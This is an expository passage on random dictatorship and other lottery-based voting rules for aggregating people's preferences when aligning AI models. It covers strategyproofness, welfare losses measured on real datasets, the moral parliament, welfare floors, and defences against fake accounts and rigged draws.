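Heitzig and colleagues prove that outcomes like these are *strong Nash equilibria*, meaning that no group or alliance of groups can gain by changing its ballots. The proof treats each group as one player and assumes that every group values the compromise at more than its own share of the electorate. A bare majority would accept a compromise worth 0.8, but an 85% majority would refuse it because the lottery is already worth 0.85 to them.

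In the electorate of 100 used for comparing rules, B can serve as the compromise. If A's 40 supporters value B at $b$, random dictatorship gives them an expected value of $0.4 + 0.35b$, so they prefer a guaranteed win for B only if $b$ is above about 0.62. MaxParC can then choose B every time, as a maximal lottery would. If $b$ is lower, A's supporters do better to rate B at 0 and keep their 40% chance of A.

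The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that voters will find it. In the 50–50 example, everyone rating C at 0 is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither group can produce the compromise alone. Cautious ratings are also fragile, because if everyone rates C at 1, one sincere opponent ends the agreement. If everyone rates it at 6, the agreement survives five refusals, but five people who like C can then refuse it at no risk and give their own ballots to their favourites.

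### Simulations and an experiment

Heitzig and colleagues compared ten voting rules in almost three million simulated decisions. The simulated voters included sincere voters, lazy voters, voters who learned by trial and error, and groups that coordinated strategically. The study measured satisfaction on a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite.

| Rule | Average satisfaction | Average chance of the likeliest option | Decisions with a certain winner |
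|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, approval and two other common rules | about 67% | – | – |
| MaxParC | 61% | 69% | 19% |
| Nash lottery | 61% | 56% | 11% |
| Random ballot | 57% | – | – |

Strategic voters gained no clear advantage over lazy ones under any of the rules. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only the strategies they had programmed, and a person might think of better ones.

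In Heitzig and colleagues' simulations, chance played a part in 81% of the decisions made with MaxParC, which doesn't support their claim that it leaves coin flips to rare occasions. MaxParC was still much less random than a random ballot, with 56% of its entropy (a standard measure of randomness), compared with 77% for the Nash lottery.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 616 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants voted in groups of five on how to divide points worth real money, using plurality for eight rounds and MaxParC for eight. They then chose which rule to use for two more rounds. If everyone had been rational and selfish, 44.8% would have chosen MaxParC, but only 32% did. People whose interests usually matched the majority's were more likely to choose plurality, as were those who found MaxParC difficult.

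Average earnings were nearly the same, at 36.3 points per round under plurality and 35.5 under MaxParC. The experiment is weak evidence that people can find the cooperative equilibrium unaided, because 53% of the MaxParC rounds included at least one computer player that replaced a missing person and played the equilibrium strategy.

### The moral parliament

Philosophers have used a similar lottery to think about a single person's decisions. If someone who is unsure which moral theory is right follows only the one they find most probable, the others have no influence. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament instead, an idea he was developing with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

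Under ordinary majority voting, if 51% of the delegates represented one theory, they would never need to bargain with the rest. Bostrom therefore imagines that the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were its share of the votes. Even a small group's votes then affect the expected result, so a large group has a reason to offer concessions. In Bostrom's example, a person who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness, might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks.

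Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the proposal and call this method *proportional chances voting*. It differs from random dictatorship, they argue, because the delegates bargain first, so the deciding vote may be for a compromise. They also worry that a real draw could select an option that almost every theory rejects. Like Bostrom, they propose that the delegates expect a lottery, while the person actually takes the option with the most votes.

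Suppose one theory has 60 delegates and favours A, another has 40 and favours B, and both value C at 0.8. The larger party expects 0.6 from a lottery between A and B, so it gains by agreeing to C. If all the delegates then vote for C, the person adopts C without a draw.

If the larger party knew that the most popular option would win, it would vote for A and get 1 instead of 0.8. The arrangement therefore depends on the delegates not knowing this. Newberry and Ord admit that real members of parliament would see through the deception, at least over time, but say we can assume that imaginary ones would not. They suggest setting aside the delegates' incentives to misrepresent their preferences in the same way. This is coherent for a thought experiment, but real voters would have to be deceived repeatedly, and they would lose the incentive to compromise once they noticed.

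The delegates must also keep their promises, so ignorance alone isn't enough. If the smaller party votes for C as agreed, the larger one can break the deal and vote for A. It then expects a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, which is worth 0.92 to that party. The same temptation undermined the agreement under random dictatorship. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to make deals but don't say what enforces them. A conditional ballot like MaxParC's would be one way to enforce them.

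Replacing the draw with a plurality vote also removes some of the minority's protection. If there is no acceptable compromise, the 60 delegates vote for A, the 40 vote for B, and the person chooses A every time. A real lottery would choose B in 40% of such decisions.

Newberry and Ord's own example shows another difficulty. Kira is choosing dinner and divides her belief among four views:

| View | Delegates | Acceptable dinners |
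|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrates matter too, but clams don't | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| All animals matter | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20 | Linguine with clams, or lentil curry |

Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But the 40 human-welfare delegates like the curry least, so they would prefer a lottery unless they got a concession on some other decision. Suppose they vote for the pie, and the 20 delegates who oppose pork vote with the 10 who want the curry, so that the pie gets 40 votes and the clams and the curry get 30 each. Delegates who expect a lottery have no reason to avoid splitting the vote against the pie, because the pie would have a 40% chance whether or not they split it. Kira nevertheless orders the pie, which 60 of the 100 delegates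 consider wrong.

Bundling decisions would let the human-welfare delegates give up the pie in exchange for something they care about more. Newberry and Ord point out that this works best if the parliament considers every decision in a person's life at once, which is far too complicated to do. If it considers them one at a time, it can miss trades that the delegates of every theory would have accepted.

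Some decisions don't need a lottery because what is at stake can be divided. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money among the charities that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to how probable they find each theory. Heitzig and colleagues likewise suggest that MaxParC could divide a budget or the seats in a parliament, giving each option a share of the resource instead of a chance of winning.

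## What random rules cost in welfare and fairness

Random dictatorship can pick anyone's first choice, even one that most people dislike. In the electorate of 100 people, it picks C a quarter of the time, although 75 people rank C last. To measure the loss in welfare, suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.6 and their last at 0. Choosing B then gives the highest total value, which is the utilitarian optimum.

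| Result or rule, with honest ballots | Total welfare | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 74 | 100% |
| Random pair | 69.7 | 94% |
| A for certain | 61 | 82% |
| Proportional Borda | 60.8 | 82% |
| Random dictatorship | 56.6 | 76% |
| C for certain | 25 | 34% |

Under a Borda count, A's supporters can make A win by falsely ranking B last. Their lie lowers the total from 74 to 61, but an honest random dictatorship achieves even less, so using it to prevent the lie loses more welfare in this electorate than the lie does. The comparison changes if B's supporters retaliate, because C then wins the Borda count and the total falls to 25. A developer who chooses random dictatorship gives up some welfare to rule out such a drop.

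### The worst case with k labelers

With $k$ labelers, a strategyproof method may reach only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. The earlier proof of this bound relied on a fixed dictator, but an appendix to the paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues extends the bound to lotteries. In its worst case, each labeler has a favourite that nobody else values, and everyone has the same second choice, which they like almost as much. With ten labelers, each favourite is worth about 1 in total, and the shared second choice is worth nearly 10. Random dictatorship never picks the shared option because nobody ranks it first, so it reaches only about a tenth of the optimum.

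The appendix has a gap, though, because it treats every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. Gibbard's theorem also allows other rules that depend on one person's ballot. For example, a developer could draw one labeler at random and toss a coin between that labeler's first and second choices. This rule is strategyproof and picks the shared option half the time, so it reaches about half of the optimum in the appendix's example.

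A harsher example restores the bound. Give each labeler 99 private favourites, all worth nearly 1, and put the shared option in hundredth place. A strategyproof rule that treats all options alike can't give a lower place on the ballot a better chance than a higher one, so hundredth place gets a chance of about 1% at most. The total is again close to a tenth of the optimum. (Favouring particular options doesn't help, because the shared option may not be one of them.)

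This argument covers rules that use only people's rankings. Preference vectors also show how strongly people feel, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has an explicit description of all the strategyproof rules that could use this information. The appendix therefore leaves open whether one of them could beat $1/k$.

Random dictatorship never does worse than $1/k$, provided that nobody's utility is negative. Let $x_i$ be labeler $i$'s favourite, $x^*$ the utilitarian optimum and $u_i$ labeler $i$'s utility. If the draw picks labeler $i$, total welfare is

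$$\sum_j u_j(x_i) \;\ge\; u_i(x_i) \;\ge\; u_i(x^*) .$$

The first step holds because the other labelers can't subtract anything, and the second because $x_i$ is labeler $i$'s favourite. Averaging over the draw gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\sum_j u_j(x_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i u_i(x^*) ,$$

and the right side is the optimal total divided by $k$. Random dictatorship therefore has the best guarantee available to any strategyproof rule that uses only rankings. A fixed dictator offers no such guarantee. If the dictator has almost nothing at stake and everyone else has a lot, the total can fall close to zero.

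For the Moral Machine's 1.3 million participants, a guarantee of one part in 1.3 million is too small to be useful. But people often share preferences. If everyone belongs to a camp whose members have the same utilities, then by the same derivation the guaranteed fraction of the optimum is the smallest camp's share of the population. In the electorate of 100, the guarantee is 25%, and random dictatorship actually reaches 76%.

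### Welfare measured against a coin flip

Wojtowicz and colleagues state in their Proposition 3 that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, even with few people. This doesn't contradict the $1/k$ guarantee, because they measure welfare relative to a coin flip. Anyone who does worse than the coin flip has negative welfare, so one person's large loss can cancel many people's small gains.

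Suppose nine labelers value answer 1 at 1 and answer 2 at 0, while the tenth values answer 1 at 0 and answer 2 at 10.

| Rule | Total utility | Compared with a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 2 (the optimum) | 10 | +0.5 |
| Coin flip | 9.5 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 9.1 | −0.4 |
| Always answer 1 | 9 | −0.5 |

Random dictatorship reaches 91% of the optimum by one measure and does worse than a coin flip by the other, although the loss is 0.9 in both cases. Percentages of the optimum are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as zero, and they look especially bad when even the best rule barely improves on a coin flip.

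The tenth labeler is in the same position as the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant. A developer who knew the stakes could give that labeler better odds in the draw. But Proposition 3 holds for any odds the developer fixes in advance, because it also covers cases where better odds wouldn't help.

For instance, suppose one labeler gives humour a weight of 9, nine labelers give it −1, and all ten give detail a weight of 0.1. In half of all requests, the choice is between a humorous, short answer and a plain, detailed one. In the other half, it is between a humorous, detailed answer and a plain, short one. The weights on humour cancel out in the total, so the best model always gives the detailed answer. But any labeler picked by the draw will decide by humour, so the answers will be detailed only half the time, the same as with a coin flip. Changing the odds of the draw affects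 how often the answers are humorous but not how often they are detailed.

Losses this severe require people to want very different things. If $\theta_n$ is person $n$'s preference vector, $\lambda_n$ their chance in the draw and $\bar\theta$ the average vector, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that

$$W^* - W_{\text{draw}} \;\le\; D \sum_n \lambda_n \,\lVert \theta_n - \bar\theta \rVert .$$

Here $W^*$ is the optimal average welfare, $W_{\text{draw}}$ is the expected average welfare under random dictatorship, and $D$ is the largest distance between the impacts of any two models the developer could train. The drawn person's best model can be bad for the average person only to the extent that the two people's vectors differ.

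### Losses in four datasets

To measure the loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preference vectors to people's choices in four areas. In the kidney data, people chose between two patients described by five features, such as years on the waiting list and life years gained. The food data came from 19 people connected with 412 Food Rescue, who each chose 45 times where donated food should go. The language model data came from 2,387 annotators who had each compared answers at least 20 times, and the researchers reduced those answers to 15 features. The trolley problem data came from Moral Machine participants who had each answered at least 100 problems.

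The table gives the loss under a random dictatorship where everyone has an equal chance of being picked, as a share of the largest possible gain over a coin flip. The third column is a rough benchmark, calculated as if every question had the average split and everyone had the same amount at stake.

| Choices about | Average majority–minority split | Loss if every question were like this | Actual loss |
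|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83–17 | 34% | 15.7% |
| Language model answers | 80–20 | 40% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 76–24 | 48% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 70–30 | 59% | 41.8% |

The benchmark uses an 83–17 split. Always giving the majority's answer then improves on a coin flip in proportion to the 66-point margin. A random draw gives that answer 83% of the time, which achieves 66% of the improvement and loses 34%. The actual losses are smaller, at least partly because the splits vary from question to question. The draw loses little on lopsided questions, which offer the most to gain.

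Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the losses as limited, and note that these datasets don't contain the pattern behind their worst case, in which a small group with intense preferences opposes a majority with mild ones. That makes a collapse in welfare less of a concern, but 26% or 42% is still a lot to lose in exchange for honest reporting. The trolley figure is also the least reliable, because the fitted vectors predicted those choices poorly, and errors in the vectors can make people seem to disagree more than they do.

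Sharing broad goals doesn't keep the loss small either. People in the kidney and food datasets mostly agreed on whether each feature counted for or against an option, but differed on how much it mattered. Annotators of language model answers often disagreed on whether a feature counted for or against an answer, yet the loss was larger for food than for language models. Two people who both care about poverty and travel distance can disagree about most close choices if they weigh the two differently.

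Pooled RLHF can itself amount to following a randomly drawn labeler, so some developers already incur much of this loss and might lose little more by switching to an explicit random dictatorship. The losses in the table matter more to a developer who could otherwise come close to the utilitarian optimum and has reason to think people would report honestly anyway.

### Equal chances and unequal results

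Random dictatorship gives every person the same chance of deciding. This is equality before the draw, and it doesn't give everyone equally good prospects. With the utilities used above, the camps in the electorate of 100 fare as follows:

| Camp | Expected value before the draw | If A wins | If B wins | If C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 40 supporters | 0.61 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B's 35 supporters | 0.59 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
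| C's 25 supporters | 0.46 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

C's supporters have the worst prospects because fewer people share their favourite. Results after the draw are also unequal, and 75 people get nothing if C wins. Choosing B for certain would give everyone at least 0.6. It would raise the expected value for C's supporters from 0.46 to 0.6 and lower it for A's supporters by only 0.01. Someone who cares most about the worst-off should therefore prefer B to the lottery here.

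The lottery is easier to defend as fair when no compromise exists. If two groups want opposite things, any fixed choice gives one of them everything, while a lottery gives the smaller group a chance. In the four datasets, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that welfare varied less from person to person under random dictatorship than under the utilitarian optimum or pooled RLHF, once people's choices were nearly free of noise. But some of the language model annotators still ended up worse off than under a coin flip.

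Making a new random draw for each query evens out the results for a group over time, but not for everyone in it. Someone who asks a model a single important question gets only one draw, as does a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car.

### Objections to deciding by lot

Gibbard found strategyproof lotteries unattractive. Feffer and colleagues quote his complaint that they leave "too much to chance" and base the result only on the ballot of the person drawn. Under majority rule, the losing side knows that more people wanted the other result, whereas the only explanation for losing a draw is that someone else's ballot was picked.

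The ballots that aren't drawn arguably still count, because they help set the odds. Each additional person who wants a result makes it more likely, and Feffer and colleagues credit the rule with giving a minority influence in proportion to its size. Under a majority vote, 49% of the ballots can have no effect on the result. But if there is only one draw and its result is permanent, a minority that loses gets nothing from its influence.

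Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions" for everybody, and Feffer and colleagues suggest that the ethics of self-driving cars may be such a decision. Drawing a new person at random for each dilemma answers this objection fairly well when there are many decisions, they matter about equally and they can be reversed, as with the tone of a model's answers. It doesn't help with a one-off choice, such as whether to release a model.

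Drawing separately for each query also has a drawback. Suppose 1% of people hold values that almost everyone else finds abhorrent. A single draw carries a 1% risk of adopting those values permanently. Drawing for each query removes that risk, but the abhorrent values then decide about 10,000 of every million queries. That may be tolerable when the result is a tasteless joke, but even one answer that helps with a weapon is unacceptable, so the developer has to rule out such answers before any draw.

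Conitzer, Brill and Freeman pointed out in a 2015 paper, cited by Feffer and colleagues, that people may have more confidence in their colleagues' preferences than in those of a random member of the population. Handing control to a stranger might therefore also seem unfair, even if the odds are proportional. The problem is worse when the draw includes people from other countries. According to other research that Feffer and colleagues cite, Swiss residents have different views from people elsewhere about how self-driving cars should behave, so a worldwide draw would often impose foreign values on Swiss roads.

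Drawing separately for each community would reduce the problem of living by a stranger's values, and so would drawing again for each query, since no stranger would then stay in charge. Majority rule has this problem too, because a permanent minority lives by strangers' values all the time. But a random draw can put one person's eccentric views into effect undiluted, whereas an average or a majority vote smooths them out.

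Random dictatorship also gives everyone the same odds, however much each person has at stake. A coin toss seems fair between two people with equally strong claims to something they can't share, but less fair between a student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant and a customer who would slightly rather not. The odds have to be equal if the only evidence of need is what people say about themselves, because otherwise anyone could get better odds by claiming to be needy.

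### Welfare floors

A *welfare floor* is a minimum level of welfare that the developer tries to secure for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose choosing the model with the highest total welfare among those that meet every floor. If $\psi$ is the model's impact and $b_n$ is person $n$'s floor, the problem is

$$\max_{\psi}\; \bar\theta \cdot \psi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_n \cdot \psi \ge b_n \;\text{ for every person } n .$$

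In the earlier example, Ann and Ben have vectors for humour and detail of (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and each request varies only one of the two traits. Without floors, the best model is always humorous and detailed, which gives Ann 1 and Ben 0.25. If Ben has a floor of 0.4, the model can be humorous only 70% of the time. Ben then gets 0.4 and Ann gets 0.55, so their total falls from 1.25 to 0.95.

The developer would reach the same solution by maximising a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floors. Here, Ben's preferences count three times as much as Ann's, so his dislike of humour exactly balances her liking for it, and the model can mix humorous and plain answers.

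Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several levels for the floor. A floor of zero ensures that nobody does worse than under a coin flip. A looser floor lets each person lose up to a small fraction, such as 5%, of the most they could have gained. A developer could also guarantee everyone at least what they would get from random dictatorship, or set the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach together. At any level, the floor protects only a person's average welfare over all queries, so they could still get a bad answer to a particular query. They could also suffer harms that the chosen features don't measure.

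On the language model data, floors worked as intended, leaving no annotator much worse off than under a coin flip. Average welfare fell as the researchers tightened the floor. Most of this loss came from a few unusual people whose floors restricted the choice of model, which shows that a small number of people can have a large effect on a model that serves thousands. If one of them had left the dataset, everyone else would have gained.

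*Public spirit*, another constraint in the paper, limits this effect by requiring people to accept some loss if others gain enough. A person must accept a loss of up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average gain, where $\gamma$ is a parameter between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.2$, for example, someone could block a change only if their loss were more than a quarter of the average gain. The developer can also cap the loss that including any one person's preferences imposes on the rest, which reduces that person's influence relative to everyone else's.

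### Whether honesty survives a floor

Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that floors are strategyproof, and the example of Ann and Ben shows that they aren't. Suppose both have a floor of zero. When both are honest, the model is always humorous and detailed, and neither floor has any effect. But Ben can report (−1, 0), pretending not to care about detail. According to this report, a humorous model leaves him below his floor, so the developer has to make it humorous only half the time. Ben's true welfare doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and Ann's falls from 1 to 0.25.

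Without the floor, Ben would have gained nothing from this lie, because Ann's weight of 3 on humour would still have outweighed his. People can exploit the floor by hiding what they like about a model, much as labelers can exploit MaxMin-RLHF by pretending to be the worst off.

Setting each person's floor at what they would get from random dictatorship does not prevent this, even though random dictatorship is strategyproof on its own. With honest reports, Ann's floor is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.5, and the only model that meets both is equivalent to the random dictatorship. But Ann can report (3, −1), pretending to prefer short answers. A random draw between her reported ideal and Ben's would then be a coin flip on both features, so both floors drop to zero. The developer goes back to the humorous, detailed model, which gives Ann 1 instead of 0.25. Ben, who reported honestly, gets 0.25, half the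 floor he would have had if Ann had done the same.

In both cases the problem arises because the developer works out the limits from people's reports, and the developer can avoid it by fixing the limits beforehand. If the developer removes some behaviours from the list and then runs a random dictatorship over the rest, each person still does best by naming their true favourite among those left. In the electorate of 100, removing C in this way would give A a 40% chance and B 60%. Total welfare would rise from 56.6 to 68.8, or 93% of the optimum, but the 25 people who wanted C would be worse off.

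The developer would need a reason to remove C that doesn't depend on the ballots. Suppose the rule dropped whichever option the most people ranked last. Honest ballots would remove C, but A's 40 supporters could get B removed instead by falsely ranking it last. B's supporters would then switch to A, giving it a 75% chance of winning. A's supporters would gain from this if they valued B at less than about 0.58.

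## How random rules hold up against confused voters, fake accounts and control of the draw

Under a strategyproof rule, nobody can gain by lying, but this helps a developer only if people would otherwise lie and if they realise that honesty is their best choice. Economists have tested both conditions in the laboratory, usually by assigning each participant an ideal result and paying them more the closer the group's decision comes to it. This way, the economists know everyone's true preferences and can count the lies.

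### Lying when it pays

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, had people vote on the quantity of a public good, with the average vote as the result. Existing theories disagreed about how much voters would exaggerate. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, say the evidence from such one-quantity experiments fits the theory that people vote for extremes, at least when the best vote is easy to find.

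Puppe and Rollmann's own experiment had 120 participants, mainly students, who voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups took the average of the five proposals. The other half took the median for each project and scaled the three medians to add up to 100.

When votes were averaged, only 5.7% were honest, excluding votes from one role in which honesty was the best strategy. When participants knew only their own ideal outcome, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. They learned to exaggerate by seeing each round's result, without seeing the other votes.

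People did less well when the best lie was harder to find. In one set-up, the predicted equilibrium required some people to vote for a project other than the one they most wanted to fund, and only 11% of votes matched that equilibrium. The best lie would probably be even harder to find for someone trying to misreport a preference vector with 23 features by answering pairwise comparisons.

The scaled median could also be manipulated. One participant wanted the projects to get 20, 20 and 60. If everyone was honest, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By proposing 35, 35 and 30 instead, this participant could lower the third median to 30. The medians would then be 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to 20, 20 and 60. None of the participants in this position found this strategy.

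Under the median rule, honesty was an equilibrium strategy in 18 of the 20 roles, but only 19% of votes were honest. Many of the lies made no difference to the result, and some participants said they had tried to irritate the others. Mean payoffs were still about 18% higher than when votes were averaged. A developer who uses a manipulation-resistant rule may therefore get better decisions without getting honest answers, and shouldn't reuse those answers as a survey of what people want.

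Lying is less common under some other rules. Tyszler and Schram, in *Information and Strategic Voting*, studied plurality votes among three options, varying what voters knew about each other and how much they valued their second choice. Some voters did vote strategically, but how much they did so depended on these conditions. Other voting experiments have found low rates of manipulation even among voters with better information about everyone's preferences. One likely reason for the difference is that every vote moves an average, while a single vote rarely changes a plurality winner.

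All these participants were pursuing ideals that an experimenter had assigned them. People asked about their real moral views might feel more obliged to tell the truth, or might care more about getting their way.

### Missing that honesty pays

Random dictatorship works as intended only if people stop lying when lying gains them nothing. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) tested this with random serial dictatorship, in which people choose in a random order. Four players competed for four cash prizes worth between $0 and $1.25, and everyone could see what each prize was worth. In one version, the players submitted ranked lists, and the organiser went through them in order of priority, giving each player the highest-ranked prize on their list that was still available. In the other, the players took turns picking a prize.

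Honesty is the best strategy in both versions, and standard theory predicts the same result for both. But 36% of the games with lists ended differently than they would have if everyone had played their best strategy, compared with 7% of the games with turns. Players made mistakes in 29% of the lists, most often by swapping the best and second-best prizes. They may have thought it safer to ask for something they were likely to get, although the organiser would have moved on to their second choice if their first was taken.

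Higher stakes didn't help when Li repeated the test with 404 people, a single round and prizes of up to $15. The failure rates were 40% when players submitted lists and 8% when they took turns, and players who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

Li's explanation is that honesty can be best without being *obviously* best. A strategy is obviously best if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of any other strategy, judged from the moment the choices diverge. A player who picks in turn and takes the most valuable prize left is certain to get it, and any other pick gives them less. But a player who ranks the prizes honestly on a list might get the third-best prize, while one who swaps the top two might get the second-best. To see that the swap is a mistake, the player has to compare the two rankings case by case, holding the other players' rankings fixed each time.

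An ordinary random ballot has the same weakness. If Cara, who supports C in the electorate of 100 people, votes honestly, A might win. If she votes for B, C could still win because the draw picked another of C's supporters. Honesty becomes obviously best if the developer draws a person first and only then asks for that person's choice. Cara then answers only if she is drawn, and she gets what she names. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* makes the same point about assigning objects, where each person moves once and chooses from a fixed set after the order is drawn at random.

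If a developer asks only the person drawn, anyone who wants to sway the result with bribes or threats knows whom to approach. Asking only that person is also impractical if a model draws a new person for every query. A developer who has to collect everyone's answers in advance could instead tell each participant to answer as if the draw had already picked them. Li notes that the theory of obviousness does not cover how a designer words the instructions, so the wording is worth testing separately.

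People handle some lotteries better than others, even when the lotteries look equally good in theory. *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2018) found in an experiment that random serial dictatorship outperformed a procedure in which people receive random items and then trade them, although both are strategyproof. Even an obviously strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee good play. One such rule for rationing a fixed supply, devised by Arribillaga and colleagues in 2023, didn't improve performance in a laboratory test.

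Confusion does limited harm under random dictatorship because a mistaken ballot matters only if the draw picks it. In Li's experiment, 29% of the lists were faulty. If the same share of each camp in the electorate of 100 mistakenly named their second choice, A would win 38.6% of the time, B 43.7% and C 17.8%. With the utilities used earlier to measure welfare, the expected total utility would rise from 56.6 to 60.3, because B is a popular second choice. The same mistakes would lower it where second choices are unpopular.

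### Who is in the draw

People can manipulate an AI system's values without misreporting their own. Baum sorts the possible manipulations by three decisions that designers must make: whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Designers can't make these decisions by consulting society's combined values, because the decisions determine what those combined values are. Baum notes that Prasad calls this the "democratic imposition problem".

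The simplest way to affect who is counted is to add fake accounts. Suppose 1,000 real people take part in a random dictatorship, and someone adds 50 fake accounts that all name option D, which no real person wants. D then has a 50 in 1,050 chance of winning, or about 4.8%. The table compares this with a majority vote.

| Real votes | The 50 fakes support | Majority winner | Effect on the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
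| 600 for A, 400 for B | D | A, as before | D rises from 0% to 4.8% |
| 600 for A, 400 for B | B | A, as before | B rises from 40% to 42.9% |
| 510 for A, 490 for B | B | B instead of A | B rises from 49% to 51.4% |

Under majority rule, fake accounts can change the result only when the real vote is close. In a random draw, they always raise the chance that the attacker's option wins. An attacker could give D a 10% chance with 111 fake accounts and a 50% chance with 1,000. If the developer draws again for each query, 50 fake accounts would decide about 48,000 of every million queries.

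This weakness arises because every honest ballot raises its option's chance of being chosen. That is usually an advantage, since it gives people a reason to vote, but it also gives them a reason to vote twice. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that a person can't gain by changing the one ballot they have.

Random dictatorship also allows an unusual defence against fake accounts. Only one ballot matters after a single draw, so the developer can check that person's identity thoroughly and draw again if the account is fake. If the check catches nine fakes in ten and never rejects a real person, D's chance falls from 4.8% to 0.5%, and the developer will rarely need more than one or two checks. To protect a majority vote equally well, the developer would have to check all 1,050 accounts. The advantage disappears if the developer draws for every query, because each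 fake account will eventually come up.

Another option is to draw people from a list that outsiders can't join, such as a population register, and invite only them. The few dozen donors, recipients and staff who voted on food donations for 412 Food Rescue were also a group that a stranger could hardly have joined unnoticed.

Excluding real people shifts the odds of a draw, just as adding fake ones does. If 300 of 1,000 participants belong to a minority and someone keeps 100 of them out, the minority's chance falls from 30% to 200/900, or 22%. Under majority rule, the minority would have lost anyway, so no one would have a reason to exclude them. Baum lists methods used in real elections, including telling opponents the wrong voting day, refusing employees time off to vote, and violence. His most extreme case is a country that loses the race to build an advanced AI system and then kills the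 winner's population so that the system adopts the survivors' values.

Baum also considers what would happen if AI systems counted as members of society. Someone could then create voters by copying software onto new hardware. In a draw, each copy would add to its maker's chance of winning, just as a fake account does. If a series of copies shared a security flaw, one attack could change all their values.

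### Who chooses the questions

Designers can influence the measured values without falsifying an answer. Baum mentions loaded questions and lists that leave out certain options. In the electorate of 100, a developer who prefers A could remove B from the list, which would raise A's chance of winning to 75%. Majority rule would offer no protection, since A beats C by 75 to 25.

Adding decoys can't raise an option's chance of winning under random dictatorship, so outside reviewers should look mainly for options missing from the list. With preference vectors, they should look for missing features. If the questions never vary how frankly a model discusses risk, nobody's vector can show that they care about it, and drawing a different person won't help.

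Advertising and propaganda can change people's values before anyone measures them. If a campaign persuades 100 of 1,000 people to switch from A to B, B's chance of winning a draw rises by 10 percentage points, however close the contest is. Baum regards some ways of changing people's values, such as teaching and open debate, as generally good. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, which voting theory doesn't provide.

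### Who chooses the rule

Baum warns that designers could survey the ethically defensible ways of combining values and pick one because it favours their own preference. In the electorate of 100, a developer who wants A can defend plurality as simple and familiar. One who wants B can point out that B beats every other option head to head. One who wants C can't win under either rule, but can defend random dictatorship as fair and get a 25% chance.

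Whoever controls the draw can do something similar to gerrymandering. Suppose 900 participants live in one country and 100 in another. If the developer draws a person directly, everyone has the same chance of being chosen. If the developer draws a country first, to treat the two countries equally, each resident of the smaller country has nine times the chance of a resident of the larger one. Both methods are defensible, so the way to guard against manipulation is to choose one before anybody knows what the participants want.

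Outsiders could also hack the system or deceive its designers. Baum compares a biased process for setting an AI system's values to the sham elections that authoritarian governments use to look legitimate. A lottery suits this kind of pretence because even a fair draw can produce a surprising result.

### Checking the draw

A developer who runs draws in secret can repeat them until a favoured option wins. If that option has a 10% chance each time, it will win at least once in ten draws with a probability of 65%, and at least once in 22 draws with a probability of 90%. The published result would look like any other. A public procedure can prevent this:

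1. The developer numbers the ballots, closes the list and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list.
2. The developer announces which future public event will supply the random number, such as a national lottery on a given date, and the formula for turning that number into a ballot number.
3. After the event, anyone can work out the winning ballot number. The developer reveals that ballot and proves that it matches the fingerprint.

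The developer has to close the list of ballots before the random number is generated. Suppose the formula divides the number by the count of ballots and takes the remainder. With 1,000 ballots, the number 123,456 picks ballot 456. If the developer could then delete one ballot, the remainder would change to 579 and somebody else would win. A developer who dislikes the winner could also use an identity check to declare the account fake and draw again. The developer therefore needs to publish the criteria for rejecting accounts before the draw and let an outsider apply them.

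This procedure proves that the draw among the listed ballots was fair, but not that the ballots came from the right people or that the questions they answered were reasonable.

Nobody can hold a public draw for each of a model's queries, so an auditor would have to rely on statistics. A fair lottery should give a 30% minority about 300 wins in 1,000 disputed cases, and would give it 250 or fewer in less than one audit in a thousand. Telling a 29% win rate from 30% with reasonable confidence would take tens of thousands of cases. A correct overall rate can also hide a bias, since a developer could let the minority win 300 trivial cases and lose all the important ones. The auditor should therefore test the important cases separately.

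### Votes and feedback from users

Public leaderboards already face false votes for a favourite model. Picking the best model by drawing one vote at random wouldn't solve this, because false votes would still influence the result in proportion to their number.

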